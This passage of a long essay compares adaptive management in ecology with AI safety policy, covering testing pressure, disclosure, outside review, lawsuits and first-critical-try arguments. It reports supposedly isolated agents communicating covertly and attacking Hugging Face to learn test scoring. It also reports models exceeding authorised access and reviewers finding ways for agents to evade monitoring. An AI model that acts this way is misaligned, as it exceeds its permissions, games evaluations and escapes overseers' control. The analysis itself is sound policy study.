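| Clearing plants and heaps of dredged soil to improve flow | Better restoration | Little or nothing, with possible savings | Under way in less than four years |
| Steadier pumping at the Deering Estate | The project was not working as intended | Under $5 million | Took six years |
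| Filling or plugging a canal to keep nutrients out of a marsh | Better restoration | At least $5 million | Still under study |

The clearing work and the canal proposal came from the same pilot experiment and went to the same agencies. The clearing work was cheap, and existing environmental approvals covered it. Filling the canal could delay other construction and might need approval from as high as Congress, which must agree if a project's cost rises by 20 per cent or more. The manatee refuge exceeded that limit too, but the law protected manatees, and the state water agency was willing to build the refuge at its own financial risk before Congress had approved it.

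The delay at Deering Estate is harder to blame on cost or on anyone hiding a mistake. The project, which opened in 2012, ran pumps at night to keep a coastal wetland wet. Staff soon saw that the water level dropped each day when the pumps stopped. They compared several pumping schedules over two wet and two dry seasons, then recommended running the pumps all day at a quarter of the rate. The experiments account for some of the six-year delay, and the National Academies attributed the rest mainly to bureaucracy, including unclear procedures and a lack of urgency.

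Managers learned faster where they needed no new approval. Since the 2010s, scientists and water managers have held weekly calls to discuss the latest measurements and decide which gates to open. The same agencies run this process, which the National Academies count as a success.

The record only partly supports Johnson and Pine, because the Everglades agencies did not hide their uncertainty. In 2015 the programme's science team published 13 urgent open questions, which it called "showstoppers", including whether the plan would provide enough water storage. Admitting this uncertainty had few consequences for the agencies, but resolving it would have cost money and might have reopened approved projects. Many targets in the 2015 document read "to be determined", and by 2024 staff rarely mentioned the document. The science team's budget and staff had shrunk substantially over the previous decade,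 while construction was receiving record funding. Green reported in September 2026 that a new study suggests the restoration needs much more reservoir space.

### Twenty years of reviews

The Everglades reviewers have had regular access, but they can only advise. In 2016 and 2018 they recommended a mid-course assessment of what the whole plan was likely to achieve. The agencies had last updated the plan's modelling in 2005 and expected to finish the next update in mid-2025. WLRN (2025), a public radio station in Miami, reported that the reviewers had also called for a mid-course correction to deal with climate change. By then Florida had spent more than $2.8 billion on the plan and the federal government another $2.6 billion.

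A court order has not guaranteed results either. Florida built wetlands to remove phosphorus from farm runoff, and a court-ordered standard limits how much phosphorus may leave them. The National Academies noted in 2022 and 2024 that only one of these wetlands met the standard. According to Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says*, the phosphorus leaving the wetlands rose between 2024 and 2025. A critic quoted in the article did not see how the state could solve the problem without more land.

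The National Academies' eleventh review, *As Everglades Restoration Projects Advance, Defining Success and Assessing Outcomes Require New Approaches*, appeared in October 2026. It reports that construction has sped up greatly, with seven projects or major parts of projects complete and four fully operating. There are measurable signs of recovery, but the agencies still can't consistently separate the effects of restoration from those of the weather. The reviewers also called for emergency action to save the Cape Sable sparrow, including moving birds to better habitat and breeding more in captivity. If that works, managers might be freer to restore the flows, but the recommendation came almost thirty years after Walters described the conflict.

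The agencies that run the restoration also sponsor the reviews. That could make reviewers cautious, though these reviewers have repeatedly criticized their sponsors. The reviews' influence is hard to measure, because the agencies might have made some of the same changes without them. But the reviews leave a public record of which advice the agencies have put off.

### The Missouri River

On the Missouri, opponents of change could bypass the formal process. The Army Corps runs the river's large dams for flood control, shipping and power, but must also protect the pallid sturgeon and birds that nest on sandbars. President Clinton vetoed a spending bill in 2000 largely because it would have blocked a change in the river's flow to help these species. In 2003 a federal judge ordered the Corps to lower the river that summer. The Corps refused, citing another court's order to keep the water deep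 enough for barges, and the judge held it in contempt.

Congress later authorized a committee of about 70 members to advise on the recovery plan, with seats for federal agencies, states, tribes and private interests. Johnson and Pine think the committee improved representation and drew more attention to social and economic concerns. An independent science review then built enough trust for recommendations on adaptive management to move forward. But some of those involved also worked outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme could do.

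Hundreds of landowners separately sued the government over floods, and in 2018 a federal court found that the Corps's changes to the river had contributed to flooding in several years. The Corps can therefore be sued both for changing the river and for failing to protect its wildlife. That probably makes a plan both sides have already agreed to safer for officials than an experiment with an uncertain result.

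Johnson and Pine chose the Missouri to illustrate their argument, so it is not an independent test. The officials' reluctance to admit uncertainty also seems to have mattered less there than other people's ability to appeal to Congress or the courts. Lee reports something similar on the Columbia River, where a programme adopted in 1984 had hardly begun its experiments when litigation under the Endangered Species Act diverted it in 1990. He recommends that opponents agree, before an experiment starts, on which questions it should answer. This would make the results harder to dismiss, but it can't stop someone from going to court if they expect to do better there.

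### Failures that nobody shared

Mason, Pollard and colleagues (2018), in *Wicked conflict*, examined how managers handled eight disputes over wildlife and land, including geese on Scottish farms, wolves in Portugal and goats on the Caribbean island of Bonaire. Eight researchers, each studying one dispute, judged that none of the programmes' managers openly told the people affected when something had failed. The usual reason was fear of losing money or support. Managers on Bonaire worried about future funding, and managers there, on Orkney and in Queensland worried that people would stop trusting them.

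The sample is small, and Mason and colleagues did not choose it at random. Even a random sample of eight with no open programmes would be consistent with up to 31 per cent of all programmes being open. The cases were also disputes, in which opponents could use an admission against whoever made it. But adaptive management often takes place in such disputes, and the people running some of the eight programmes already called them adaptive.

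Programmes can have a financial reason to hide failures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a programme loses 10 per cent of its funding if it reports a failure, and 40 per cent if it hides one and is found out. A manager who cares only about money will hide the failure unless the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. If the funder cut only 2 per cent after an honest report, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent. Funders can therefore encourage honest reporting by making smaller cuts after it, and outside reviewers can encourage it by making hidden failures more likely to be discovered.

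Mason and colleagues suggest that managers and funders formally agree to share the risk of failure. American aviation has a similar arrangement. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

Johnson and Pine want agencies to reward managers who change course because of evidence. They also propose that every programme keep a record of its predictions, actions, results and reasons for any change, and update it each cycle. A senior manager would have to sign a written justification before calling a programme adaptive. These reforms would be cheap compared with a large experiment. But the officials who would have to adopt them have often done well under the existing system, so pressure may have to come from outside.

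### Why AI companies find it easier to start

Ecological programmes mostly struggled to begin experiments, whereas AI companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing models. AI companies will therefore probably have more trouble stopping a release and publishing what went wrong.

Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault that would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. Another month of testing would have an 80 per cent chance of catching the fault. That month is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 million = $20 million to the company and $200 million to everyone else. If the company would lose $100 million in sales to its rivals during the month, it is better off releasing the model now. The test is still worthwhile for society, partly because most of those lost sales would go to another company.

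| Situation | Value of testing to the company ($ million) | Cost of the delay to the company ($ million) | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release without testing | 20 | 100 | No |
| The company must also pay for harm to others | 220 | 100 | Yes |
| It must pay for that harm, but the race is closer | 220 | 300 | No |
| Every company has to test for a month | 20 | 10 | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but they show why competition can undo good intentions, and why a rule that binds every company may work where a voluntary promise fails. They also show a limit of liability, since a company may accept the risk of a large payment if losing the race would cost it more.

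There is some direct evidence of such pressure. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of OpenAI's models were getting days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and it said in 2025 that automation had made its testing more efficient. Competitive pressure and automation may both have shortened the tests, since automation can reduce a week of a team's work to an hour. Competition has also weakened companies' written rules, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training.

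### Stopping a model

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies do not always give in to competitive pressure. But the decision delayed its next model by only weeks, and the company soon had a replacement to sell. Stopping a whole line of development would be much more expensive, and staff at the leading companies have begun to discuss whether doing so is necessary.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to deploy future leading models only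 internally. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Employees of these companies often own shares in them, so warning that a product can't be sold goes against their financial interest. This makes the warning more credible, although a claim to have an extraordinarily powerful model can also impress investors. The Axios report does not show how many employees hold each view or which test results worried them. Neither company committed in its reply to stopping at a particular result.

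Anthropic is right that internal deployment can be dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Keeping a model internal reduces the public's exposure to its faults, but it also prevents customers and independent researchers from finding them. If the model speeds up the company's research, the company can profit from it without releasing it. This reduces the commercial pressure to release the model, but gives the company little reason to stop using it.

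### Publishing what went wrong

AI developers have done better at disclosing their own failures than the eight programmes that Mason and colleagues studied. OpenAI disclosed that its own tests had failed before the sycophancy episode, and later described how an internal model had worked around restrictions, which outsiders would probably never have discovered. OpenAI's *Research and releases* also lists a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports. Another item gives findings and commitments after the company's models carried out unauthorized activity on Australian government websites.

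Six reports are a good start, but readers would need the total number of incidents to judge what they represent, as with Anthropic's disclosures. When a model acts on someone else's website, the owner may notice, so the company gains less by staying silent, whereas usually no one outside the company sees a failure during training.

Companies have also discouraged candour. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI apologized and released former employees from these terms. This is close to what Johnson and Pine describe, because employees who wanted to speak freely had to give up a great deal of money. It also supports their view that institutions need outside scrutiny, since OpenAI changed the policy only after a journalist exposed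 it.

Safety work can also lose resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. OpenAI has since expanded other safety work, so the episode is weak evidence of its total safety spending today, but it shows how a company can break a promise about resources without outsiders being able to check. The Everglades science team similarly lost staff while construction grew.

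### Reviewers from outside

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

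The right fix depends on that distinction. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have made this less likely by storing them elsewhere. If they were trying to learn how to score well, hiding the answers would not remove the motive, and training that rewards high scores may be part of the cause. An outside investigator has less reason than the company to prefer the explanation with the easier fix. But METR's review came after the damage, and METR depended on OpenAI for the records.

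One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then took part in a more preventive review. They spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October 2026 that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. By the time OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that month, it was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

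The reviewers found a specific gap and OpenAI closed it within about three months, which is stronger evidence for outside review than anything in the Everglades record. The comparison is a little unfair to the Everglades agencies, because OpenAI could change its software without asking Congress or sharing control with a state government. OpenAI could also have refused the review. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. This arrangement protects its judgement better than a fee would, but a reviewer that needs a company's permission still has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

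OpenAI has published its priorities for third-party assessments, which it thinks should cover training, evaluation and deployment. That scope would include internal models as well as released ones. However, reviewers would be more independent if someone other than the company set the terms and could require a follow-up assessment.

### Lawsuits and legislation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*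 reports that the non-profits rely partly on company leaders' own warnings about the danger.

A court can order a company to hand over documents and, if the company loses, to pay or change its conduct. The threat of this may influence a company long before any judgment. Walters described a similar calculation on the Hudson River, where environmental groups wanted power plants to build cooling towers that could cost $1 billion. A 10 per cent chance of having to build them meant an expected cost of $100 million. An experiment to find out whether the plants were harming the fish would have cost several million dollars a year, so it seemed worth paying for. But nobody could tell the owners whether the chance was 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and at 1 per cent the experiment might not have seemed worthwhile.

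Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. If companies that speak openly about their problems are easier to sue, others will learn to say less. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and a plaintiff can quote that phrase in court. California law generally prevents plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, but it gives much less protection to a company that describes the problem in public.

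A duty to report would reduce that advantage, because developers would face a penalty for staying silent. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify.

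Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

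In the invented example above, a month of required testing was worthwhile because every company had to do it. The approval rule in the MONITOR Act could have the same effect for companies that sell in the United States. It would do less about models that a company uses only internally, for which on-site evaluators would be more useful. The liability in the SAFE AI Act resembles the second row of the example's table, and in a close race it could fail for the same reason as the third row.

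| Outside check | Access | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, on the Everglades | Regular reviews required by law | Outside scientists, though the agencies sponsor them | None |
| METR, after the Hugging Face attack | Records held by OpenAI | Separate from the company, but dependent on it for access | None |
| California's lawsuit | Documents that a court orders the company to produce | High | Only if the state wins or the company settles |
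| SAFE AI Act, if passed | Evaluators inside companies | Government employees | The regulator could block a dangerous model |

The European Union already has some of these powers. Under its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it, from August 2026. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so it is doubtful that they cover a model that a company keeps for itself in California.

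A body with formal power over a company may still be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's non-profit board used its authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A government evaluator would not depend on employees' goodwill in the same way, but might come to identify with the company after years on site. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at power plants can stay at one plant.

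The SAFE AI Act combines access, independence and power better than the checks now in use in the United States, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, withheld GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 in less than three months. Until Congress acts, the reviewers who know most about the strongest internal models will mostly depend on the companies' invitations for access.

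## Repetition, reversibility and speed

Managers can use what they learn from a mistake only if they have another decision to make and the mistake has not destroyed what they manage. Holling set both conditions for trial and error in 1978. Later ecologists wrote fuller checklists for deciding when adaptive management is worth trying.

### Problems that suit the method

In *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006) argue that adaptive management often fails because people use it on unsuitable problems. They want managers to ask beforehand how long results will take, which uncertainties would change a decision, what the costs and risks are, and whether the people and institutions involved will support the work. They applied these questions to hypothetical but realistic cases.

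A trial of tree fertilizers raises few difficulties. Seedlings respond within two or three years, foresters can choose plots at random, and a failed plot does little harm elsewhere. Testing river flows to restore endangered salmon below a dam is much harder. Trying three or four flows for up to four years each would take 12 to 16 years, and replication would double that. Some people would also refuse to experiment on an endangered species whatever the benefit. Gregory and colleagues would settle for passive adaptive management of the river's flow, with triggers and responses agreed in advance.

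Managers who thin a forest to protect a town from wildfire can learn whether it works only when a wildfire comes, which might be halfway through the trial, fifty years later or never. A good comparison would also mean knowingly leaving some communities at higher risk.

Gregory and colleagues recommend stopping rules, which halt an experiment when a result crosses a set threshold. They also think an experiment may be safer than keeping the present policy if a species is likely to die out under that policy.

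Johnson and Pine list seven screening questions from earlier guidance and suggest a method other than adaptive management if the answer to any of them is no. The questions require decisions that recur, uncertainty that research can reduce, and a fair amount of control over the system. They also exclude "deep" uncertainty, because people who don't know what they don't know can't write down the rival explanations to test. Applied strictly, these rules would exclude many problems where people most need to learn. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with endangered species.

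### A halibut experiment too risky to run

Walters cites the Pacific halibut as a case where experimenting would have been unacceptably costly or risky. Scientists had long argued over whether fishing or the environment caused the large swings in the number of young halibut joining the stock. Thistle's *As Free of Fish as a Billiard Ball Is of Hair* quotes Walters and Hilborn's 1992 complaint that the stock's history fitted both explanations equally well, even though its data were arguably the best of any fishery in the world.

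Managers normally cut the catch when a stock declines. If the stock then recovers, the reason could be the cut or better ocean conditions. To separate the two for halibut, managers would have to allow heavy fishing to continue during a decline. If the environment had caused the decline, young halibut should eventually become plentiful again. If fishing had caused it, the experiment would make the decline worse. Walters accepted this objection to the experiment, although he thought most arguments about the cost and risk of experiments were excuses for delay.

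Waiting later provided part of the answer, because natural changes in climate supplied some of the contrast that managers could not safely create. In *Effects of Climate and Stock Size on Recruitment and Growth of Pacific Halibut*, Clark and Hare (2002) compared long records of the stock and the climate. They concluded that the environment explained most of the variation in the number of young fish, while changes in halibut growth rates came from the size of the stock.

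That did not settle how hard to fish, since boats can still remove too many adults when few young fish are replacing them. The Pulitzer Center's *Pacific Halibut on the Edge* reports that the stock is now probably at or near its lowest on record. Some experienced crew members fear that fishing has made a natural decline worse.

### The conditions applied to AI

Whether AI deployment meets these conditions depends on the kind of failure. The table compares a common fault, such as invented facts, in a hosted model (one that runs on its developer's computers) with a catastrophic failure of a far more capable model. The first seven conditions come from Johnson and Pine, and the last two from Gregory and colleagues. The table's answers are inferences, since both checklists concern natural resources.

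| Condition | Common fault in a hosted model | Catastrophic failure of a far more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| The decision maker has authority to act | Yes | Yes for its own model, no for its rivals' |
| The decision recurs | Yes | Disputed |
| People can agree on measurable goals | Yes for invented facts, disputed for political answers | Disputed |
| The choices are limited in number | Yes | Yes |
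| Scientists can model the likely response | Yes | Disputed |
| Monitoring can test the predictions | Yes | Disputed |
| Later decisions can change | Yes | No, once the failure has happened |
| Results arrive in time | Mostly | Disputed |
| A stopping rule can limit the harm | Yes | Disputed |

Adaptive management suits common faults in hosted models better than almost any problem in ecology, because the developer can see thousands of cases, try a fix on some users and withdraw it the same week. Slow effects, such as growing dependence on a model, are the main exception.

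Catastrophic failures are more like the wildfire. If a safeguard is meant to stop terrorists from building a weapon with a model's help, a year without an attack is weak evidence that it works. Foresters can't set fire to a town to test a firebreak, but developers can pay experts to attack the safeguard on a copy of the model. Testers can stage only the attacks they think of, though, and they may be unable to imitate a system more capable than themselves.

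People also disagree about goals, and monitoring cannot settle that disagreement. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but some would accept a small risk of one to speed up medical research, and others would stop development altogether.

### Worlds where iteration fails

Wentworth (2022) observes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that in most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thinks that humanity will probably survive if this works for advanced AI, so the danger lies mostly in the cases where it doesn't, and safety research should concentrate on them.

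Suppose, with invented numbers, that iteration has a 90 per cent chance of working, in which case the risk of disaster is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of failing, in which case the risk is 50 per cent. The first case adds 0.9 percentage points to the total risk and the second adds 5. About 85 per cent of the risk comes from the less likely case, so a developer who is right that iteration usually works could still be preparing for the wrong problem.

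Wentworth mentions two well-known ways iteration can fail: AI abilities could jump suddenly, or a model could behave well to deceive its testers. He ​spends more of the essay on ordinary failures. An executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages may find that the messages disappear but the errors remain. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings of its answers has much the same problem, because it rewards faults the raters overlook.

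The GPT-4o update gives this argument some support. Because the model was trained on users' ratings, the A/B test did not reveal its flattery, but users and staff noticed it within days.

Another failure is not knowing what to ask. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works perfectly, and the owner publishes the plans without ever asking whether it could easily become a bomb. More tests of its electrical output would not have led the owner to ask.

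Wentworth uses leaded petrol as a historical example of a slow harm. Engines ran more smoothly with it, and Wentworth argues that only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the damage. The full harm did take decades to measure, but there were warnings early enough to justify caution. Workers making the additive died in 1924, and public health experts warned the following year about lead in exhaust fumes. Leaded petrol is therefore also an example of decision makers not acting on what they know.

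Wentworth's division between cases where iteration works and cases where it fails is too sharp, because feedback varies in speed and clarity, and researchers can sometimes improve it. If they can read signs of deception in a model's internal activity, they can use trial and error on a fault that was previously hidden. Wentworth values that kind of research for this reason.

The best use of research time also depends on where progress is possible. In the invented example, the cases where iteration fails account for about five and a half times as much danger as the others. If an hour's work cut the danger in those cases by less than about a fifth of the percentage it could cut in the others, researchers would still do more good by improving ordinary testing.

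### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more specific argument about irreversible failure. Developers may eventually build an AI system that could kill or permanently overpower humanity if it tried. He calls their first attempt to make such a system safe the "first critical try", because if it fails badly enough they will not get another attempt.

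Yudkowsky (2022) writes in *AGI Ruin* that people could solve the alignment problem given a hundred years and unlimited attempts. But simple, reliable solutions often come late. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function that passed on training signals badly. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked better. Yudkowsky expects the first critical try at alignment to rely on the equivalent of the older function.

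Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) illustrates the argument with space probes. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982 they sent one to protect its battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

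NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, eleven months into its journey. Fuel vapour had most likely leaked, built up slowly in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced a leak over eleven months without gravity. Yudkowsky points out that the probe's journey was continuous, which did not help once the probe was beyond repair.

Both examples are limited as comparisons with AI. Viking 1 had worked for more than six years, far longer than planned, before it failed, and NASA could build other probes after losing Mars Observer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that losing a probe was final for the mission but not for humanity. The comparison shows that continuity and careful testing don't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how likely an AI system is to fail.

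Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that having only one try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Every sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker could not learn from a fatal poison, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things, such as landing on the moon, on the first attempt by learning enough in less dangerous conditions.

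Carlsmith adds that a critical try might be avoidable. If defences are strong and power is widely spread, no single AI system may ever be able to take over. A takeover by several systems working together would be harder to prevent, because people may depend on some AI systems to guard against others. Many systems could also seize power without coordinating. If they did so over a long period, people would have more time to correct each case. The attack on Hugging Face, in which supposedly isolated agents communicated, suggests that keeping systems apart will be difficult.

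The debate has continued in the comments on *Irretrievability*, where one commenter quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who expects experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot before any critical try. Sam Marks, another researcher, suggests that models may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to practise. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied people can learn something beforehand, and that the question is whether they can learn enough.

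If that is the disagreement, analogies cannot settle it. A developer could gather evidence by testing whether safeguards designed for one model still work on the next, and whether they fail more often when the gap in ability between the two models is larger.

Developers could also prepare to find and repair a dangerous model after building it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this for early AI systems with roughly human-level abilities. Safeguards would let the company correct course if it had built or released a model with the wrong aims. This makes the first attempt less critical but, as with Viking 1, it works only if the fault leaves the means of correction intact. A developer can test that by having one team secretly train a model to misbehave and another team try to detect the problem.

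### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

In response to worries about a single decisive moment, OpenAI says it views progress as continuous, with each model providing lessons for the next. It has some evidence that such lessons carry over to new situations: after pausing a long-running model in 2026, it found that improving the model's results on tests built from real incidents also improved the model's behavior in later use. But that evidence comes from repairs to one model, and a much more capable successor would be a harder test.

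MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views rather than those of the whole institute, objects that continuous does not mean slow. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, and a trend can be very steep. OpenAI itself expected that within a few years AI would begin to change the world more than the world has changed since the 1500s.

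Kolt and colleagues note that a model's general ability to predict text improves steadily as developers add data and computing power, while particular skills can appear abruptly. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best earlier models had solved 2 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent. A developer that tracked only text prediction could be surprised by a sudden gain in an important skill.

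MIRI disagrees with OpenAI mainly about what to do when the risk is unknown. OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to learn from deployment. MIRI replies that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that may kill everyone, and that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would cause human extinction, people should wait until they know how to build it safely. MIRI also thinks a company that wants to build superintelligence should first have to show that it is safe, which is close to Brundage's objection about the burden of proof.

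The halibut fishery supports part of this reply. Walters was as keen on experiments as anyone in fisheries, but he thought an experiment could be too dangerous to run. The fishery's history also shows that people can learn while they wait, although in this case nature kept changing the halibut's conditions and scientists kept measuring the results. Researchers would learn much less from a pause in AI if they spent it only arguing about theory. They could instead use it to study existing models, some of which they still understand poorly.

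OpenAI and MIRI therefore disagree partly about whether researchers can learn most of what they need from today's models. If they can, waiting would do little harm to safety. But if the important problems appear only in more capable models, a pause would delay both the danger and the discovery of those problems.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in one mathematical model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. Scaling up reveals information, and so does the passage of time. Learning by doing is risky because the company can't scale back down, while learning by waiting delays any benefits. The company also cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success.

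They prove that a regulator who does not know exactly what the company will learn or want gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may go slower than the cap. If a company that is keener on the technology than society is still holds back, it has a reason to think waiting is worthwhile, and its caution can't make society worse off in the model. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still have reason to follow later.

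The result is a good argument for a moving cap rather than a permanent ban or no limit. It does not determine how fast AI should advance, because the regulator must first supply the probabilities and the values at stake. The model also has only one company. With several, each may go right up to the cap because it fears the others, so the regulator could learn less from a company's willingness to go ahead.

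### How careful iteration might succeed

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, replies to Wentworth by imagining extremely careful developers with a roughly human-level AI system. The system is mostly "corrigible", meaning it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. The developers control how many copies run, read its reasoning, study its internal activity and set traps to catch bad behaviour. Harms asks whether they could gradually make the system fully corrigible.

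Harms thinks they would probably fail, but says nobody can know this in advance. The estimate combines three chances of disaster: 25 per cent from a jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception and hidden faults, and 70 per cent from confusion about what corrigibility is. The chance of surviving all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

That figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. Halving the probability of each danger raises the chance of success to about 43 per cent. Harms also treats the dangers as independent. If they tended to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent with the same three estimates. Harms describes the calculation as thinking out loud, and it is most useful for seeing which disagreements matter.

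In the comments, Wentworth objects that training can reward a system for appearing to search its own mind for faults, which may be easier than really searching. Harms compares the system to an algebra student, arguing that one correct answer might come from cheating, but a student who passes many different tests with the teacher out of the room probably understands algebra. Wentworth replies that people who use something easy to measure as evidence of something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related.

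The northern cod case gives each of them some support, since trawlers' catch rates misled scientists for years but other measurements were available to check those rates against. A developer is more likely to notice that a measure is misleading if it also uses others that would go wrong for different reasons.

### An illustration of repeated risk

A simple model shows how the argument depends on the balance between learning and growing ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first release has a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm. After each release, the developer's learning multiplies the risk of the next by 0.7, while the next model's greater ability multiplies it by c. If no earlier release has caused irreversible harm, the risk of release n is 1% × (0.7 × c)ⁿ⁻¹.

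Each release has 0.84 times the risk of the one before if c is 1.2, and 1.05 times if c is 1.5. The total risk is one minus the chance that every release is safe.

| Number of releases | Total risk if ability multiplies risk by 1.2 | Total risk if ability multiplies risk by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 12% |
| 20 | 6% | 28% |
| 40 | 6% | 71% |

The developer learns equally well in both columns, but the total levels off near 6 per cent in the first and keeps rising towards certainty in the second. The dividing line is at c = 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Evidence that a developer learns from its releases is therefore not enough to show that continuing is safe, because it must also learn faster than the danger grows.

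A run of safe releases would not reveal which column the company was in. If both columns were equally likely at the start, the safer one would, by Bayes' rule, have a probability of only 52 per cent after ten releases without a disaster and 57 per cent after twenty. The company would have to learn from smaller failures and near misses, which are useful only if they resemble the large failure it fears.

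The model also assumes that risk changes smoothly. Suppose the developer is in the safer column for ten releases, but most of its lessons then stop applying. If the trend continued, the eleventh release would have a risk of about 0.2 per cent. If its risk were 10 per cent instead, the total risk would rise from 5 to about 15 per cent. The record of the first ten releases would look the same in either case, which is roughly Yudkowsky's concern.

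### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up that option. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model or change it. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

When a company publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can study the model without the company's permission, repeat one another's experiments on identical copies, and return to it years later. A company that offers only a hosted model can refuse access or retire the version that somebody was studying. Open weights therefore strengthen the monitoring and learning in adaptive management, but they make a release much harder to undo.

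A staged release can also become permanent by accident. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A company that plans to widen access to its weights in steps should assume that the first step might make them permanently public.

Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, developers should first test what others could turn the model into. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's High threshold. The test suited the decision, but it could cover only the methods known in 2025, and people can later apply better ones to the same weights.

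Hosted models are easier to withdraw, but withdrawing one can't recover stolen data or make someone forget instructions for a weapon. Users may also resist the withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Fisheries managers face a similar difficulty, because closing a fishery can be hard even when they have the power to do it.

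### Months against decades

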